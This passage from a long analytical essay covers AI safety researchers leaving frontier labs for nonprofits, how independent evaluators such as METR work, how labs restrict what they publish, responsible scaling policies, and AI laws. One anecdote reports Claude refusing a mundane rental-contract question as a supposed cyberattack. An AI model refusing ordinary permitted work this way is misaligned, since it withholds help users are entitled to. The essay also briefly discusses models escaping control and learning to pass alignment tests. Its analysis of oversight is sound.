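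Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better, so a much stronger model than Sparrow, the DeepMind chatbot that wrote racist poems, might be expected to avoid that mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability but did not want to rely on it. He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable a mundane question about his rental contract, and it had refused to answer, apparently mistaking the question for a cyberattack. This example is weaker than Sparrow's because the model was being too cautious, but it does show that a recent model can still apply a sensible rule in the wrong place.

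Irving also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. During development, it reached an apparently superhuman rating by playing against itself, then lost badly to a person. The developers changed something and it became truly superhuman. They could fix the problem because the failure was obvious and harmless, which an alignment failure in a superintelligent model might not be.

Amodei's published views are more cautious than the position Irving remembers. *Core views* warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In 2022 Amodei said that researchers should not naively extrapolate from past models. Both men therefore expect sudden changes. Amodei chose to build large models and study the jumps as they came, whereas Irving wants to model the later jumps on paper before anyone reaches them.

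They also both want a variety of safety methods, and Amodei explained why with simple arithmetic. If two methods each catch 90% of a model's bad behaviour and their misses are unrelated, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. If they miss the same things, 10% does. In its launch post, Resolution argued that safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Methods tested only on models that researchers can supervise might well fail together on models they can't. In that case, adding another such method would help much less than Amodei's calculation suggests.

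Irving's account depends on his memory, but some written evidence exists from the time. In his April 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said that more experimentally minded researchers tended to be more optimistic about a cluster of questions, including how much people would be able to verify, how alien a model's knowledge would be, and whether developers could get by with solving problems as they arose. His own best guess about how AI might cause human extinction included systems that generalise "kind of pathologically" over long time horizons. Amodei described all seven people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic as fairly empirically minded.

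So the technical researchers on each side probably did differ in outlook, but that difference does not predict very well where they worked. Irving stayed in labs for about five years after the blackboard argument, and at DeepMind he trained language models despite his doubts. Barnes shares the experimental approach of Anthropic's founders but built an evaluator. Brundage's audits would be useful whichever man was right.

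Irving suspects that the difference has also grown because of who left the labs. He compares this to evaporative cooling, in which the fastest molecules escape and the remaining liquid gets colder. If the people who most distrust generalisation leave, those who stay will be more optimistic on average, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Whether building models does harm

Kokotajlo comes closest to refusing on moral grounds to build AI. He left OpenAI because he no longer expected it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI, and his group now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Irving has also felt morally uneasy about safety work that speeds up AI.

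Christiano does not fit this explanation. In 2021 somebody asked him to imagine that his research had clearly made the long-term future worse, and to explain how. He answered that, among other things, alignment techniques might bring dangerous AI sooner by making it useful enough to deploy, and his work might help irresponsible projects look safe. But he thought people usually overestimated such side effects. Even if he tried full-time to advance AI, he wrote, he would be "a small part of that effort". He made up a much larger share of the safety work that would suffer if AI advanced too quickly.

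If, hypothetically, 10,000 people were advancing AI and 100 were working on alignment, one more person would add 0.01% to the first group and 1% to the second. A researcher who did some of both could therefore speed AI up very slightly while making a noticeable difference to safety. Christiano was comfortable with that tradeoff as long as alignment work was really helping.

The remark suggests that Christiano didn't leave OpenAI to avoid speeding AI up, and he was still recommending the company to people who wanted to do applied alignment work. But his estimate was about one researcher, and someone who starts a frontier lab with a dozen experienced colleagues and $124 million is no longer a small part of the effort. One reader also objected at the time that if safety researchers were right about where AI was heading and most of the field was wrong, they might advance it far out of proportion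 to their numbers. The remark therefore leaves open whether Christiano would have been willing to found a lab himself.

The lab founders also believe that AI is dangerous. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thought the filing still understated the danger by quite a lot. While working at Stripe, Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei saw how much a few people in technology could affect the world, for good or bad, which led her towards AI.

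The Amodeis differ from someone like Kokotajlo over how much harm comes from training one more frontier model. Dario Amodei compared a large model to a computing cluster. He said it starts out blank and what matters is what developers do with it afterwards. On that view, a careful company does little harm by building one. The comparison leaves out competition. A new frontier model can push rivals to move faster even if its owner uses it only for safety research. *Core views* accepts that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and calls this a difficult trade-off.

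Christiano has since become much more worried about the speed of AI development. In November 2026 he called on labs to stop improving their training algorithms for now. He was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation at the time, so he objects to what the labs are currently doing but is still willing to help run one.

### Team, rank and money

Starting a frontier lab takes people who know how to train large models, and Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI for two years. Even if he had wanted to start a lab, he would have had great difficulty hiring a team or raising money.

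Anthropic's first funding round was about 470 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to ARC. Anthropic had around 40 people by the time of its second round, which was $580 million according to the EA Forum.

Much of the money came from the same small circle of donors:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first round. He was also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money.
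- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that round. He also pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant-making, which supports the AI Futures Project.
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led the second round. The FTX Foundation also gave money to ARC.

These backers were willing to fund both kinds of organisation, and ARC received less mainly because it was meant to be small. It planned to hire about two researchers in its first year and had no use for $124 million. Its small grant is therefore poor evidence that a lack of money kept its founder from building a lab.

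Christiano had run OpenAI's alignment team and helped make reinforcement learning from human feedback practical. With that record, he could very probably have joined the lab that several of his colleagues were starting that same winter, but he began ARC alone.

Irving started with more money than Anthropic did: Resolution's grant was $160 million, while Anthropic's first round in 2021 was $124 million. Pirate Wires (2026) noted that the grant was around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. But the cost of competing has risen far more. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has now raised $141 billion, about 880 times Resolution's grant, and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. By 2026 a grant of that size could no longer start a frontier lab, so Resolution's founders never really had to choose between a nonprofit and a lab of their own.

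Resolution's founders could still have joined an existing lab. They admitted in their launch post that this would have solved several problems, including how to get access to models, maintain security, and see how training works at a lab. When it announced the grant, Resolution said the gap in capital between nonprofits and labs had long held the field back. A simple shortage of money or talent does not explain why the founders chose to accept these disadvantages.

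### Distrust of the old lab's leaders

Distrust can make people leave a lab, but it doesn't seem to determine what they do next. Kokotajlo distrusted OpenAI's leadership and founded a nonprofit. Others who were unhappy with OpenAI, including Amodei and Sutskever, built or joined labs. Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei had concerns about the company and left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Sutskever had tried to remove Sam Altman. Christiano and Brundage both founded nonprofits while recommending OpenAI as a place to work.

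Two moves from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 support this, because both researchers chose the same employer despite giving nearly opposite accounts of the company they were leaving. Jan Leike left in May, publicly accusing OpenAI of letting products take priority over safety, and Wccftech reported that he then joined Anthropic to lead its alignment work. John Schulman followed in August. He wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to "hands-on technical work", and he stressed that his decision was personal and not due to any lack of support for alignment at OpenAI.

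Leike and Schulman also make a good comparison with Irving and Christiano because all four had held similar jobs. Irving's departure left Christiano in charge of OpenAI's alignment team. Leike took over from Christiano, and Schulman became head of alignment after Leike left. Their ranks were too similar to explain why Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic while Irving and Christiano eventually founded nonprofits. The kind of work they wanted explains this much better. Christiano left to do theory, and Irving set up Resolution largely to do theory that labs neglected. Leike and Schulman wanted to work directly on large models. When Schulman left Anthropic after about six months, he went to Thinking Machines Lab, another new developer.

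Irving fits the pattern less closely, because he went from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to government before founding anything. His first move also shows that people could work on frontier models without starting a company. Amodei's group could have tried to join DeepMind in 2020, as Irving had, but they wanted control of a whole organisation so that nobody above them could choose a different strategy.

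## How independent and how influential these organisations are

Founding a nonprofit let these researchers choose their own strategy, but all of them still need donors, and several need things only a frontier lab can give them.

### Who pays

| Organisation | Main known funders | Latest known sum | What it needs from labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 (2022 grant) | Little so far; eventually access to training runs |
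| METR | Foundations, individuals, the Audacious Project, UK AISI | About $71 million in commitments (2026) | Unreleased models, internal records, free computing |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major donor | – | Little directly, but it uses METR's findings |
| AVERI | Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, an insurer, lab employees | $7.5 million (January 2026) | Agreement to outside audits |
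| Guidelight | – | – | Published documents |
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Trials of its methods on large models |

METR has the widest range of supporters. METR's *Updates* records that it raised the $71 million in the six months to August 2026. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), also by METR, reports that its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED that backed METR and the research institute RAND jointly. METR's listed donors now include the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The European AI Office provides a small part of its income, in return for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

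METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. It uses the tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations.

METR has become stricter about donations from lab employees. Barnes once wrote that it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by a frontier company's employees or at their direction. AVERI, which doesn't carry out audits itself, accepts money from lab staff below executive level.

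A rule about employees does not cover investors. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were early investors in Anthropic. So was Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares from the FTX bankruptcy estate in 2024.

These donors could lose money if an evaluator's findings damaged Anthropic. They could lose far more if governments delayed superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project wants, yet Tallinn's fund is one of that group's two main supporters. Their shares are a good reason to disclose the connection, but owning them does not seem to have stopped the donors from funding work that threatens their investments.

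Reliance on a single donor may matter more. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at first, so it could have ended the project by withdrawing its money, whatever the research had found. Resolution does not publish assessments of Anthropic or its rivals, so an investor's money poses less of a conflict of interest for it than it would for METR.

### What labs control without paying

METR could replace a donor more easily than it could replace access to an unreleased model. Labs attach conditions to that access, and the conditions changed a good deal during 2026:

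| METR's work | What it could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | The best internal models of four companies, with their raw reasoning, and other private information | No approval of the public report, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model before release | OpenAI had to approve the text |
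| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could say that it had |

Companies do not always use the powers they hold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had removed nothing and that its comments had led only to small changes in wording and method. By contrast, Anthropic heavily redacted the November study, though METR could still state its main conclusions.

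A subtler weakness of the Frontier Risk Report is that the public would not know if another company had joined the pilot and then left. METR let each company leave without any announcement at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end.

As a hypothetical example of such a rule, suppose 100 companies take part, 50 have a serious problem, and the evaluator finds 40 of those problems. The 40 companies then withdraw. The public sees 60 clean reports, 50 of them correct, so a clean report is still some evidence that a company has no serious problem. But the public never learns about the 40 problems the evaluator found, and nobody outside can tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part.

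METR also admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stood by its conclusions. One reader replied under the online summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which is hard to dispute.

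METR (2026) set out six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few people may see. Only the researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the labs' secrets, but it also means that most of METR's own staff cannot question an assessment while their colleagues are working on it.

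On 15 October Anthropic offered better terms, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require some redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

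Anthropic's announcement also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's use of free tokens from Anthropic does not fit the second condition well, because METR would have to buy tokens or do less research if Anthropic withdrew them.

### Whether evaluators lend labs credibility

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier lab to give evaluators such as METR this kind of access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was nothing like a bank supervisor and that presenting it as one would help Anthropic avoid real oversight.

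METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent money to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

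Critics also complain that evaluators are small and have little power over the labs. METR has told journalists that it employs about 35 people, whereas Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

Gyges overstates some of this. Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations, but METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Gyges also says that the industries societies allow to regulate themselves are mostly in entertainment, which overlooks the industry body that oversees American brokers, although a government regulator supervises that body. The objection about power is much harder to answer, because bank supervisors can compel a bank to hand over records and order it to change, and METR can do neither.

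METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, which would be unlikely if it existed mainly to make the company look good. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of automating AI research in a catastrophic way. The original review found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review and said it expected the public version of the report to change to match.

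The second disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was substantial but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the company's report was less certain. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

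The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic had set its own threshold at roughly a doubling, so readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its staff did. Only someone with access to both versions could have found the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

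These cases count against the idea that METR merely makes AI companies look responsible, but they do not show how much it leaves unsaid. Readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, regards that as a problem for the whole field. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can support. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about it, and on that view giving six people better access is useful but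 does not replace publication.

### Responsible scaling policies

METR's most widely copied idea is the responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which safeguards a model with those abilities would need, and what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. The tests therefore have to set a threshold that models have not yet reached. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that could improve the efficiency of running AI systems as much as a top engineer could in a day. If a developer's model passed this test, the developer would have to add much stronger protections before going further.

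Although Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR (then called ARC Evals) published its general description of the idea, Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and inspiring the company's own. This is one of the clearest examples of influence in the history of these organisations. OpenAI published a similar policy that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By February 2025 METR's list also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

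Anthropic's first policy promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

That argument has some merit, but it applied just as much in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only when keeping it would hurt the company, and competitors are the main reason it would. METR had designed the framework, but it had no say in whether Anthropic kept to it. Anthropic did delay a training run later in the year, on terms it chose at the time.

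The policies still changed what outsiders can check. Anthropic now writes regular risk reports on its models, and METR published five reviews of them between October 2025 and November 2026. Because Anthropic has put its reasoning in writing, reviewers can point to specific errors in it, as the May review did. METR has thus had more effect on how Anthropic argues that its models are safe than on whether it stops building them.

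### Laws on outside assessment

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by stating that they used none.

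New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows the Californian law closely. An early draft required annual outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement.

The European Union goes furthest, through the code of practice for general-purpose AI it published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models that pose systemic risks. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Under the second exception, the shortage of auditors that worries Brundage could excuse a company from external testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

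AVERI and Guidelight cannot have shaped any of these texts as organisations, because both began in 2026. METR's influence is more plausible but indirect. All three texts expect developers to write down their thresholds and safeguards, a practice METR had proposed and the labs had adopted. But by then the labs and many other groups were promoting it too, and the official sponsors of SB 53 were advocacy organisations, not evaluators. METR's contract with the European AI Office gives it a more direct role in how the EU carries out its rules than it had in any American law.

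SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the June 2024 "right to warn" letter had asked for something similar. He also publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 1047. The letter publicised the demand, but legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers, and SB 1047 already contained such protections before the letter.

METR has also sent the federal government comments on proposed rules and guidance since 2023. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate about the Hugging Face break-in. That autumn Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge gives evaluators more work but lets the companies choose them.

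### The political reception of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reached a more senior reader than METR's technical reports usually do. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

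The committee in the scenario faces the same dilemma. A reader can finish the story wanting a treaty or wanting to win the race. Two months after the interview, the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. There is no good evidence that Vance reading the scenario changed any decision.

In July 2026 Axios described the administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. That was more than a year after *AI 2027* appeared, and far more capable models had come out in the meantime, so the scenario deserves little of the credit. Its effect on people who already worry about AI is easier to see. After Anthropic announced its slowdown measures in November, both the group and outside researchers used the group's model to judge them.

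### Where a safety researcher does most good

Every founder of these nonprofits had to decide that leaving a lab was worth the loss of access. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

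He argues that frontier labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can. A lab can set an example in how it tests for danger, give credible evidence that its own models are dangerous, and support regulation that it will have to obey. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He also thinks he could do good in a particular job there even if he were wrong about the company as a whole. And if governments did slow AI down, he argues, somebody would have to use the extra time to learn how to make it safe.

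Much of this rests on a comparison with a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Carlsmith says he is less sure of the answer than he would like. The benefits he lists also depend on decisions that a new employee does not make. Three months after he arrived, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other labs did not, one of the more demanding examples a lab had set. He also raises a doubt about his own job, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, however well those are written.

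He took some precautions. He can write publicly in his own name without Anthropic's approval, except about his work there. He decided to accept Anthropic equity for the time being, partly because he could donate some of it, but recognised that it might bias him. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict with METR's work.

In August 2026, Joe Benton left a job on Anthropic's safety team, the kind of job that Carlsmith's argument recommends, to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but feel trapped. They think less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

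Benton thinks the solution is for companies to hold back together. He believes even keeping AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and he is optimistic about the technical means of doing so. But political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies, which could face antitrust claims if they agreed to restrain themselves. He does not expect the political will to appear while only the companies know the state of frontier AI. A lab could lose control of its systems or set off an intelligence explosion without the public knowing. He therefore wants companies to report their progress and near-misses, meet minimum safety standards, and allow checks by independent assessors.

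METR's November study is an early test of this theory, with mixed results. Outsiders learned of the speed-up at Anthropic, and forecasters changed their predicted dates because of it, but the company decided how much of the evidence everyone else could see. Visibility may also fail to produce restraint, because each government may decide to hurry if it learns that the other country's labs are speeding up.

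In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Benton and urged safety-minded staff in general to leave the frontier labs. Carlsmith's essay, written almost a year earlier, had made much of the case for leaving. He accepts that Anthropic employs a worrying share of the people who care most about safety. They may start to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and their presence can make the public trust it more than it should. Carlsmith joined the company even though he expected to make that concentration slightly worse.

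Labs compete hard for skilled researchers, and a company that lost most of its safety staff at once, rather than a single researcher, would have trouble presenting itself as careful. The people who left would also be free to explain why.

If a lab's safety researchers all left at once, the lab could carry on without them. Its models would still need safeguards, and the people left to build them would be those least worried about the risk. Even Irving, who wants more safety researchers to leave, thinks a simultaneous exit would probably be bad. The organisations in this field could not employ them all, either. METR has about 35 staff and the AI Futures Project has seven, while AVERI set out to pay for 14 and Resolution hopes for 80 at most, or about 136 people in total. Universities, governments and new nonprofits could employ more, but only over time.

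Critics of the nonprofits say that people who leave a lab can only advise it, but most safety researchers inside a lab can only advise too. METR has no power beyond advice, and AVERI's auditors would have to rely on customers, insurers or governments to act on their findings. Brundage had told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do before he left, and the fear among Benton's former colleagues was not enough to slow Anthropic down. People who leave lose these private conversations but can repeat their advice in public, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. Christiano is the only one of these founders who now has formal authority over a frontier lab, through his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which he got five years after leaving OpenAI.
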